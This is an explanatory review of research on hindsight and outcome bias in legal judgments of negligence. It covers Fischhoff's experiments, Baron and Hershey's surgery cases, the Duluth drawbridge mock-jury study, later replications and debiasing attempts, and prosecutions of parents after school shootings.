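# Hindsight and outcome bias in legal judgments of past conduct, and in the evaluation of AI agents

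## What is a court supposed to judge, and how can knowing the outcome distort it?

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who have learned an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the rater knows exactly what the decision-maker knew. Psychologists began measuring hindsight bias in the 1970s and outcome bias in the 1980s, mostly with short written cases and student volunteers. Both biases matter to courts because they nearly always judge conduct after it has led to an injury. They also matter to anyone else who evaluates a decision after seeing its result, such as a hospital reviewing a death or an engineer scoring an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps).

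In law, knowing the outcome causes the most difficulty in negligence cases, where courts judge whether a person took reasonable care given what they knew or should have known at the time. Most lawsuits over traffic accidents, medical injuries and unsafe buildings are negligence claims.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a warehouse owner skips an inspection of old wiring, a fire starts, and a neighbour's stock burns. To win in court, the neighbour must prove four things. The first is that the owner owed the neighbour a duty, meaning a legal obligation to take care. The second is that the owner breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable owner would have been. The third is that the breach caused the harm, meaning that an inspection would have prevented the fire. The fourth is that the neighbour suffered damage, which here is the burned stock.

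The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, has to hear about the fire to decide causation and damage. But to decide breach, they must ask whether a reasonable person, with the information available on the day the owner decided against the inspection, would have made the same decision. Lawyers call this an ex ante judgment, one made from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know the outcome. An ex post judgment takes the outcome into account. Every trial takes place after the outcome, so the jury or judge must make the ex ante judgment already knowing about the fire.

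One reason to judge conduct ex ante is that people can adjust it only to risks they can perceive when they act. Another is fairness. If two owners with identical wiring skip the inspection for the same reasons and only one has a fire, they were equally careful or equally careless, but only the one who had the fire will end up in court. A rule that made him pay regardless of the care he took would be strict liability. Courts impose that for some activities, such as blasting with explosives, but it is a separate rule from negligence.

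Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, note that the law of many nations limits judgment to what a defendant could reasonably have known at the time, and they give a medical example. A patient sues a physician who missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it. The later X-ray is useful for treating the patient now, but it is no evidence that anyone could have read the earlier one correctly.

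*Hindsight Bias In Legal Decision Making* (Harley, 2007) says that American jurors must rejudge the past while trying to ignore how it ended. Much of the risk of bias arises when they decide what a defendant "should have known". This is a question of foreseeability, whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm before it happened, but everyone in the courtroom already knows that it did happen. The systematic review *Hindsight bias and law* (Harley, Connolly and Bernstein) finds hindsight bias outside negligence too, in medical malpractice, forensic investigation, patent law and criminal law.

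### The Hand formula

"Reasonable care" is vague, and the best-known attempt to make it precise comes from Learned Hand, an American federal judge. He set it out in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under the Hand formula, a person had to take a precaution if its cost was less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm:

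B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the loss if the harm occurs.

In the warehouse example, a $2,000 inspection would remove the risk of a fire that would destroy $100,000 of stock. The expected loss equals the cost of the inspection when the risk is 2%, so skipping the inspection is negligent only if the risk is higher than that. A juror asked before any fire might put the risk at 1%. The expected loss would then be $1,000, less than the cost of the inspection, and the owner would not be negligent. After hearing about the fire, the same juror might put the earlier risk at 4%. The expected loss would then be $4,000, and the owner would lose the case for the same conduct.

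Jurors rarely do this calculation. Judges usually instruct them to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and often nobody has a reliable figure for P, so jurors rely on their own sense of how likely the accident was. They may also misjudge L, the loss a careful person would have expected. If they have seen photographs of a catastrophe, they may use the loss that occurred instead.

A fourfold exaggeration does not always change the verdict, though. A juror who moves from 0.1% to 0.4% is just as biased as one who moves from 1% to 4%, but still finds for the owner. The number of verdicts that hindsight bias changes depends on both its strength and how many disputes lie near the threshold for liability.

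### Two errors that can occur separately

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a case that later researchers have often borrowed. A 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Suppose the man dies, and two reviewers examine the decision.

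Suppose one reviewer has not seen the 8% figure and has to estimate the operation's risk herself. She would have said 8% beforehand, but knowing that the patient died, she says 20%. She then criticises the physician as she would anyone who took a 20% risk, whatever the outcome, so she shows only hindsight bias. A second reviewer has the hospital's statistics and believes the risk was 8%. He shows only outcome bias, because he calls the decision bad since the patient died and would have called it sound had the patient lived. In terms of the Hand formula, the first reviewer uses the wrong value for P, while the second has all the right values but bases his judgment on the outcome, which is not part of the formula. Reliable statistics would therefore correct her estimate but would not remove his bias.

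In real cases, a reviewer may make both errors, inflating the risk and also holding the death against the physician. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People judged the harm to have been more probable after a harmful outcome than after a neutral one, and as a result they attributed more negligence and blame.

An outcome can also be fair evidence about facts the person judging hasn't been told, so to demonstrate bias, an experimenter has to tell participants every relevant fact the outcome could reveal.

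### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

In the founding study, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know. One described the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and the others covered a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read the account with no ending. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes was, based on the passage.

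Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34%, compared with 57% among those who read that the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the estimates were 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

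Fischhoff also expressed the shift as a multiplier on the odds. It ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96, so hearing of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. In the warehouse example, the average multiplier would turn a 1% risk into about 1.9%, just under the 2% line, and the largest would turn it into about 3.4%, well over the line. These figures are only a rough guide, because none of his outcomes started below 6%. But the multiplier was larger for less likely outcomes, so it may be larger for accidents, which are usually unlikely.

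This alone does not show that anyone was wrong, because there is no true figure for the chance of a British victory in 1814, and a reader might reasonably learn something from the result. Fischhoff's other two experiments address that objection. In one, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". Their estimates for the reported outcome still exceeded those of the uninformed group in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. In the other, 94 students took part, and those who knew an ending had to guess what students without one had answered. Those guesses can be checked against the uninformed students' actual answers, and they were too high for the reported outcome in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average.

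These two tasks are the most similar to a juror's. Asking people to disregard the outcome reduced the effect by only a point or two, which was not statistically significant.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcomes

Baron and Hershey asked participants to judge decisions with different outcomes. They supplied the probabilities so that any effect of the outcome could not come from a distorted estimate of risk.

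| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good rather than a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 4.97 higher for surgery chosen by a physician, 4.15 for surgery chosen by the patient, 3.50 for decisions about testing |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.91 higher |
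| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.90 higher for the decision, 3.41 for competence |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let a fellow student choose gambles for them | After wins 18 grew more willing and 1 less; after losses 5 grew more willing and 20 less |

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, participants rated a physician's choice of heart surgery 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Every participant saw both versions, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Afterwards, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

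A patient's death may be evidence about the physician's skill, or about facts the physician knew and the reader did not, which could justify a lower rating. This is unlikely to explain the results of the third experiment, because a fair roulette wheel settled the gambles and participants could assume that the chooser knew no more than they did. Ratings also varied with what a declined gamble would have paid. A man who took a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. In the fourth experiment, the physician only made the decision and other staff operated, and Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought the outcome was relevant to the rating. The effect was smaller but still present.

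In the last experiment, the better outcome went with the worse decision. A fellow student chooses between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and a mystery deck of unknown make-up. A red card wins $20 for both the student and the participant. In one version, the student tries the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck is short of reds, but not after a win. Yet 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student make their future choices after seeing wins, when the student had reasoned worse, and only 3 of 29 did after seeing losses.

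### Replications and the size of the effects

A study of twenty undergraduates is weak evidence about jurors. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw one version. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. On the same scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The standardised differences (d, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations) are 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, which are large by the usual conventions of psychology. However, the study used a single scenario, and because every participant learned some outcome, the results can't show how much of the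 gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

Negligence law rests on the principle that outcomes should not count in judging a decision, so the low support for it here ought to worry lawyers more than the headline figure. Only 44 participants endorsed the principle, and even they rated the decision higher when it succeeded (d = 0.64). Nearly all of the few students in Baron and Hershey's study had endorsed it, but most of this larger and more varied sample did not, at least for a surgical decision.

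*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version of the same case. Average ratings were again higher after success (1.66) than after failure (0.88). This is weaker evidence because the questionnaire lists two death rates for the operation, 8% and 2%, so the two groups may not have been rating the same gamble.

Fischhoff's result has had a bumpier time. Chen and colleagues repeated his second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found d = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications. A companion study with 608 participants, which FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists, repeated a related experiment of 1977 and found d = 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil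 and found no significant difference; pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12. (FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024 with a similar title and almost the same wording of the result. It may be the same data, so one failure is the safer count.)

A single failure weighs little against the accumulated research, which two meta-analyses have pooled. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, and called the effect small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. At d = 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome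 gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who do not.

Neither average applies directly to a courtroom. Both teams found larger effects with "almanac" questions, about facts such as the distance between two cities, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones with real events and case histories, which are closer to what jurors hear. Much of the pooled research also predates preregistration, and such research tends to overstate effects. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated the share of people who might decide differently because of the bias. The minimum was zero, and the maximum ranged from 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome. On a jury of twelve, 27% is about three people.

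### Why the ending is hard to set aside

Researchers measure hindsight bias in two ways. In a memory design, people make a prediction, learn the outcome, and then try to recall what they predicted. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used this design to study predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. For events they believed had happened, people later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. In a hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome, another does not, and both estimate how likely it was. Fischhoff's 1975 experiments used this design, as did the best-known legal study, Kamin and Rachlinski's 1995 drawbridge experiment.

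Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is a belief about what one could have known ("I knew it would happen"). In their account, each level builds on the one before it. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes a competing view in which the three are independent and can occur alone or together.

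Jurors have no earlier prediction to misremember, since they learn of the accident and the conduct together, but they can still misremember the evidence. Roese and Vohs describe a study by Carli in which participants read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted the ending. Feeling that the outcome was inevitable or foreseeable threatens a verdict more directly. A juror who feels that the accident was bound to happen will find it hard to believe that it had been unlikely, and one who feels that anybody could have seen it coming has already let knowledge of the outcome decide whether it was foreseeable.

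The feeling of inevitability comes from building a causal story. Fischhoff asked his readers how relevant each fact in the passage was, and their answers depended on the ending they had read. Those who read of a British victory gave the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 out of 7, while those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. He proposed that people absorb an outcome into what they already know too quickly to notice, which would also explain why they fail to undo the effect when asked. Roese and Vohs add that a more coherent story produces a stronger bias, and that even a surprising outcome strengthens it if people find an explanation for the surprise. A negligence trial requires such a story, because the claimant must prove causation by showing the jury, step by step, how the skipped inspection led to the fire.

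People also show more hindsight bias when an outcome is easy to explain. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people who had to give two reasons for what happened showed more bias than people who had to give ten. Two reasons come easily, and people mistake that ease for certainty. Motives may play some part too. People who lose something within their own control, like defendants, tend to say they could never have seen it coming, whereas bystanders, like jurors, tend to say they knew it all along. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought their data pointed to thinking, more than motives, as the main cause.

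Outcome bias needs a further explanation because it appears even when people are told the odds. Baron and Hershey suggested that people overextend a usually useful rule that bad results come from bad decisions. They also suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, but ratings of those arguments supported this in only some of the cases. Some participants seemed to treat luck as a personal trait; one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Aiyer and colleagues found that after a failure, participants were less inclined to think that most people would have made the same choice (3.78 against 4.04 on a five-point scale), which may also contribute to outcome bias. The gap is small and the analysis was exploratory, but juries must answer a similar question about what a reasonable person would have done.

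The effect of learning an outcome may be partly reversible at first, although the leading memory-based accounts treat it as permanent. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested this with 90 participants. When the outcome was printed on the page with an instruction to disregard it, participants put its probability at 59%, against 50% for scenarios they judged without knowing the outcome. When they judged the same scenario again minutes later, with the outcome removed from the page, their estimates fell to 49%. Salmen and colleagues conclude that people were responding partly to what the task seemed to call for, because an experimenter who displays an outcome prominently and says to ignore it also signals that it matters. The participants were psychology students who had just read an explanation of hindsight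 bias, so they may have been unusually good at adjusting their answers to fit the task. Two weeks later this flexibility was gone, and estimates followed whichever answer a participant had given last, biased or unbiased.

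## How much does a known outcome change jurors' findings of negligence?

Hindsight distorted the probabilities that Fischhoff's readers gave, but a distorted probability may not change a juror's verdict in a negligence case. To measure the effect on verdicts, researchers describe the same situation to two groups. The foresight group decides, before any accident, whether to take a precaution. The hindsight group learns that nobody took the precaution and that an accident followed. Its members then act as mock jurors (research participants who decide a simulated case) and decide whether the defendant is liable. If the accident had no influence, the share who found the defendant liable would be about the same as the share who chose the precaution.

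### The drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, made this comparison with 76 Stanford undergraduates. In their story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. No boats pass in those months, and the city has to decide whether to pay an operator to stay on and raise the bridge if ice or debris begins to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator only if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10% a year. The recording participants listened to gave them both sums and the 10% threshold, so they only had to estimate the probability.

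Each participant heard one of three half-hour recordings, accompanied by slides. In the foresight version, 25 students heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. In the hindsight version, 26 students heard a trial. The city had decided not to hire an operator. During an unexpected thaw, a barge had broken loose and lodged under the bridge with blocks of ice, and the river had flooded a bakery, whose owner sued. Six witnesses gave practically identical testimony in both versions. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never reached the height of the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector claimed there had been four or five cases in 40 years, but could not recall any specific one. In the hindsight version, the judge told the students to estimate the probability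 from the information available when the city made its decision.

At the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) chose to hire the operator, and the other 19 chose not to. At the trial, 15 of 26 mock jurors (57.7%) held the city liable for negligence in not hiring the operator.

The remaining 25 students heard the same trial with an instruction intended to reduce the bias. At the start, the judge asked them to consider how the events leading up to the accident could have turned out differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood, and to think of the money wasted on an operator with nothing to do. Before they decided, the judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which the flood might have happened differently or not at all. Of these students, 14 (56.0%) held the city liable, almost the same share as without the instruction.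 Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the students did not have to follow it. In the earlier experiments where considering alternatives had helped, people had to state reasons why another outcome might have occurred.

### How much weight the drawbridge result can bear

The groups were small, so the gap of 34 percentage points is a loose estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 59 points. The effect of the instruction is even less certain. The data are compatible with anything from a 29-point decrease in findings of liability to a 25-point increase. Kamin and Rachlinski found no sign that the instruction helped, but their data don't rule out that it does.

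It is also unclear how knowing about the flood changed the verdicts. Students at the trials gave higher probabilities than students at the hearing, which is consistent with hindsight bias. But 14 of the 76 participants answered 5% and another 11 answered 15%, which suggests that many chose a figure to fall on one side of the threshold. Students who favoured the operator or held the city liable gave an average of 15.9% at the hearing and 17.8% at the trials, while the others gave 7.0% and 6.5%. The students may have estimated the risk and then applied the threshold, or they may have picked a verdict and then a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two, though they think hindsight bias explains the verdicts either way. If the students picked the verdict first, sympathy for the baker or plain outcome bias could have produced the same figures.

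A hearing and a trial also differ in purpose, not just in what people know, because a committee looks for the best plan while a trial invites people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that this makes no difference to a defendant, since a precaution that looked adequate beforehand would still be indefensible in court. They are right, but the cause matters to anyone looking for a remedy, because correcting jurors' estimates of risk would not reduce their wish to blame someone. To keep the two versions parallel, Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction that the claimant has the burden of proof, and they concede that this may have enlarged the gap. They add that some of the error may have been in foresight, since people may underestimate the chance of things that have not happened yet. In that case, the hearing group's 24% would be too low a standard for judging the jurors.

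Kamin and Rachlinski's participants were students who decided alone. To defend the use of students, they cite a 1989 experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry on a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal police search. What a search turns up doesn't affect whether it was legal, yet students and adults called for jury service both favoured the person suing more when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence. Kamin and Rachlinski had no evidence about the effect of deliberation, but they note that most civil cases settle, so the people who assess liability are usually lawyers, clients and mediators, who don't deliberate as a jury either.

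Matt Groebe later adapted the case for college students, who read a transcript, and reported the results in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants. Of the students who did not know the outcome, 41% voted to require an operator, while 95% of the mock jurors who learned the full extent of the damage held the city liable. The gap is larger than in the original study, but Groebe gives no sample sizes. The groups' estimates of the flood's probability did not differ significantly, which makes it harder to explain the verdicts by hindsight bias alone.

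The effect is probably also larger in the drawbridge case than it would be in an average lawsuit, because the evidence allowed estimates both above and below the 10% threshold.

### Therapists and a railroad

Two later experiments recruited members of the public instead of students. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, LaBine and LaBine (1996) asked 297 community residents about therapists with potentially dangerous patients. The Supreme Court of California had decided in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous has a duty to take steps to protect the potential victims. A therapist who fails in this duty may be sued for negligence. Participants read about a patient's treatment. Some were then told that the patient became violent, some that he did not, and the rest were not told what happened. They all rated how foreseeable violence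 was, how reasonable the therapist's actions were, and whether the therapist was negligent.

Participants who read that the patient became violent were more likely to find the therapist negligent than those in either of the other groups. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable. In the surgery experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, the gap could equally have come from credit for success or blame for failure. This experiment included a group that read no ending, and participants who knew of the bad outcome were harsher than that group, which is the comparison that matters for a defendant. LaBine and LaBine consider their findings consistent with Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's estimate that as many as 18% to 27% of people may change their decision when the task is unfamiliar. The task would be unfamiliar to most jurors, who seldom know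 much about therapists' professional standards.

*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) examines punitive damages, which a court can add to ordinary compensation to punish a defendant and deter others. The law generally reserves them for conduct worse than simple negligence, such as recklessness. People eligible for jury service watched a videotaped summary of a case about a railroad ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous section of track. A third decided, without being told of any accident, whether the railroad should have to comply. The others learned that an accident had occurred and decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages.

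According to The Jury Expert, 33% of the foresight group thought the trains should stop, while 67% of the hindsight group found against the railroad. The average estimated probability of an accident was 34% in foresight and 59% in hindsight. The odds were therefore about 2.8 times as high in hindsight, compared with an average of 1.96 times in Fischhoff's first experiment. The 34-point gap in verdicts is almost exactly the same as in the drawbridge experiment, although the participants were older and more varied and the legal standard was supposed to be harder to meet.

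But the two groups again answered different questions. In The Jury Expert's account, the railroad had carried on despite the order, so some of the mock jurors may have been punishing it for defiance as well as for the risk. Hastie and colleagues also asked half their participants to answer as jurors and half to give their personal opinions as citizens. Those answering as jurors showed slightly smaller hindsight effects when they judged liability, so taking the role seriously may help a little, though most of the effect remained.

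### Does a worse injury lead to more findings of negligence?

Under the Hand formula, the verdict should reflect the loss that a careful person would have expected, not the loss that occurred. Hastie and colleagues tested this by telling some mock jurors in their hindsight condition that the railroad accident had caused $240,000 of damage and others that it had caused $24 million. The jurors reacted to the fact that an accident had happened, but the hundredfold difference in damage had no effect on any of the study's measures.

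Other evidence suggests some effect. In a second experiment by Groebe, mock jurors read the drawbridge trial without being told how bad the flood had been. Some first read about a flood that did minimal damage and then described the most likely damage to the bakery. The others read about recent devastating floods in Nashville and described the most severe damage they could imagine. In the first group, 52% found against the city, compared with 76% in the second. Both groups had the same evidence about the city's conduct, though the Nashville story may also have made floods seem more common. Woody (1999), in a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, found that mock jurors could not ignore the claimant's injury when deciding on punitive damages.

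Across a larger body of research, the severity of an outcome has only a small effect on judgments of responsibility and blame. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) cites a meta-analysis by Robbennolt that found average correlations of 0.08 between severity and judgments of responsibility, and 0.17 between severity and blame. These correlations account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation in people's answers. An average can hide large effects in particular cases, and it is easier to stay detached about a sum of money for environmental damage than about a paralysed claimant in the courtroom. Still, whether harm occurred seems to influence findings of liability more consistently than how severe it was.

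### From the outcome to negligence and blame

If jurors base their verdict on how probable they think the harm was, correcting that estimate should correct the verdict. Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń tested this in the ten preregistered experiments of *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*. In their main story, a strawberry farmer named Ms. Russel houses her seasonal workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending, the river stays low. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

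In the first experiment, 169 people read one ending each. Those who read about the deaths rated a flood as more likely (d = 0.66) and thought Ms. Russel had less reason to expect a dry year (d = 0.78). They also agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which was the measure of negligence (d = 0.61). With an effect of that size, the average person who read about the deaths rated her more negligent than about 73% of the people who read that nothing happened. Those who read about the deaths also blamed her more (d = 0.70) and thought she deserved more punishment (d = 1.18).

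Kneer and Skoczeń then used a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect passes through others. The deaths made people think that Ms. Russel had had less reason for her optimism. The less reason they thought she had, the more negligent they found her, and higher ratings of negligence went with more blame. With those two ratings in the analysis, the outcome had no significant direct effect on blame, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment was direct. This suggests that better estimates of risk would reduce the outcome's influence on findings of negligence more than on punitive damages.

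The order of these steps is less certain than the effects themselves. Everyone was asked about probability first, then negligence, then blame, so someone who blamed Ms. Russel on reading about the deaths could have adjusted the earlier answers to fit. The study also compared a bad outcome with a harmless one, whereas the standard for a court is what people would think without knowing any outcome. If reading about a dry year made Ms. Russel look wiser than she was, these effects overstate how much knowledge of a bad outcome hurts a defendant.

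### When one person sees both outcomes

A difference between two groups is a bias only if people don't think, on reflection, that the outcome should count. To test whether they do, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 people both endings side by side, one for Ms. Russel and one for an otherwise identical Ms. Miller. About 80% rated the two women as equally negligent. The average effect on negligence became small but did not disappear. In a second story, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through a usually deserted junction, and either meets nobody or injures another driver. Of the people who saw both versions, 90% gave the same rating in each for negligence and 86% for blame, but only 48% for deserved punishment.

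Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the effect of outcomes on negligence judgments is an error by people's own standards, but that many people do think punishment should depend on results. The conclusion about negligence is persuasive but not certain, because putting two almost identical stories on one page also makes it obvious that a consistent person would give the same answer to both. It also seems to conflict with the survey by Aiyer and colleagues, in which very few people agreed that outcomes should not count in judging a surgical decision. Perhaps people hear "was this a good decision?" and "should she have been aware of the risk?" as different questions. If so, the second is much closer to what a court asks, and people's considered answer to it agrees with the law.

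### Three attempts at a remedy

Kneer and Skoczeń tried three ways of reducing the effect. In the first, participants estimated the risk before they learned the ending. In the second, they read both possible endings and then learned which one had occurred. In the third, they read that the case had gone to court and that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table gives the effect of the bad ending in the flood story, in standard deviations.

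| What participants saw | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| One ending, after estimating the risk | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Two possible endings, then the real one | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending and the expert's 5% | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the results from the flood and driving stories, showing participants both endings significantly reduced the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence, and so did giving them an expert's assessment of the risk. Having participants estimate the risk before they learned the outcome did not significantly reduce the effect. This would also be hard to do in court, since jurors usually know that something went wrong before they hear any evidence.

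Presenting two endings worked, whereas asking people to think of alternatives had no detectable effect in the drawbridge experiment. This may be because the mock jurors in that experiment had to imagine other outcomes for themselves, when the judge told them to half an hour into a trial full of evidence about a flood. Kneer and Skoczeń wrote out the other ending, in which the workers enjoy their new kitchens, and showed it to every participant. The drawbridge groups were also so small that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

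In a real trial, jurors would rarely hear a single expert figure that nobody disputes. Each side can call its own expert, and in American courts the parties choose them. Even with no rival expert in the experiment, more than half of the participants put the probability of a flood above the 5% they had just read. The effect of 0.28 was not statistically significant in a sample of 169, but the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real effect.

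### When people know how careful the defendant was

When a story is vague about how careful the defendant was, readers may make their own assumptions. Nobes and Martin (2021) suspected in *They Should Have Known Better* that these assumptions explain much of the apparent influence of outcomes. In their story, Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves at the roadside because her little brother asks her to. The pile contains either some sticks or two hidden children, whom she kills. In a first study with 343 people, Nobes and Martin described her as not negligent, negligent or reckless, or gave no information about her care. People who got no information rated her about as negligent as those who read that she was negligent.

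When Nobes and Martin varied the description, it affected blame far more than the outcome did. In the first study, the description accounted for 31% of the variation in blame and the outcome for 2%, each measured after setting aside the effect of the other. In a second study with 341 people, the figures were 48% and 7%. Nobes and Martin conclude that researchers have often overestimated the effect of outcomes on moral judgments and underestimated the effect of negligence.

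The negligence rating matters more to a court, though, and the outcome's effect on it is harder to call slight. People rated Cynthia more negligent when the children died, even though most of them had read a description of how careful she was. Converted to standard deviations, the difference is about 0.47 in the first study and 0.74 in the second, which is close to or above Kneer and Skoczeń's 0.61. These averages include the people who read no description, but they show that an outcome can have a small effect on blame and still have a substantial effect on negligence, which is what a jury has to decide.

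Punishment depended on the combination of negligence and outcome. In the second study, 50 of 60 people would have jailed Cynthia when she was negligent and the children died, compared with 10 of 57 when she was careful and the children died. Nobody would have jailed her when she was negligent but hit only sticks.

Nobes and colleagues found a clearer limit to the influence of outcomes with a different story, in which a man named Garmess comes home, hears noises upstairs and finds someone in his daughter's bedroom. In their second experiment, with 241 people, he carried a gun, a baseball bat or nothing, and the person was either an innocent visitor who died or a burglar who ran off unharmed. When Garmess was armed, people rated him as considerably more negligent if the visitor died than if the burglar escaped. When he was unarmed and merely called out, startling the visitor into falling down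 the stairs, the death made no significant difference to ratings of negligence, blame or punishment. Negligence ratings in the unarmed version averaged only 1.3 out of 10, so to raise them much, the death would have had to make an obviously careful act look careless. This fits the drawbridge case, where there was evidence on both sides and the outcome could more easily change the verdict.

Nobes and colleagues also dispute that the remaining effect is an error. Someone who reads that the visitor was innocent learns of a possibility that readers of the burglar version may never have considered, and could reasonably conclude that Garmess should have considered it too. The outcome would then be evidence about his conduct, and whether it is good evidence depends on what else the person judging knows.

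### Parents of children who commit shootings

Foreseeability is central to a new kind of case that American prosecutors have recently brought against parents whose children commit mass shootings. *Irresponsible parental gun ownership could become a factor in custody disputes* (Zug, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Jennifer and James Crumbley became the first parents convicted of involuntary manslaughter for a mass shooting by their child, after their 15-year-old son killed four students at a Michigan high school in 2021. In March 2026, Colin Gray became the first parent convicted of murder in such a case, after his 14-year-old son killed two students and two teachers. These are criminal cases, with a higher standard of proof than a negligence claim, but jurors have to ask a similar question about what a parent should have foreseen. School shootings are very rare, and warning signs that look unmistakable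 afterwards may have looked like ordinary teenage trouble at the time.

Dixon (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, a thesis at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, ran three experiments on how people judge a parent's handling of a gun before a school shooting. In the first, people who knew the outcome estimated its probability as higher, as hindsight bias predicts, but did not judge the parent more negligent or culpable. A school shooting may be so improbable that even a much higher estimate still seems low. Participants may also have judged the parent's handling of the gun by a standard that had little to do with probability. *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists* reports the same pattern among 235 psychiatrists, whose knowledge of a suicide or homicide affected their assessments of risk but not of negligence.

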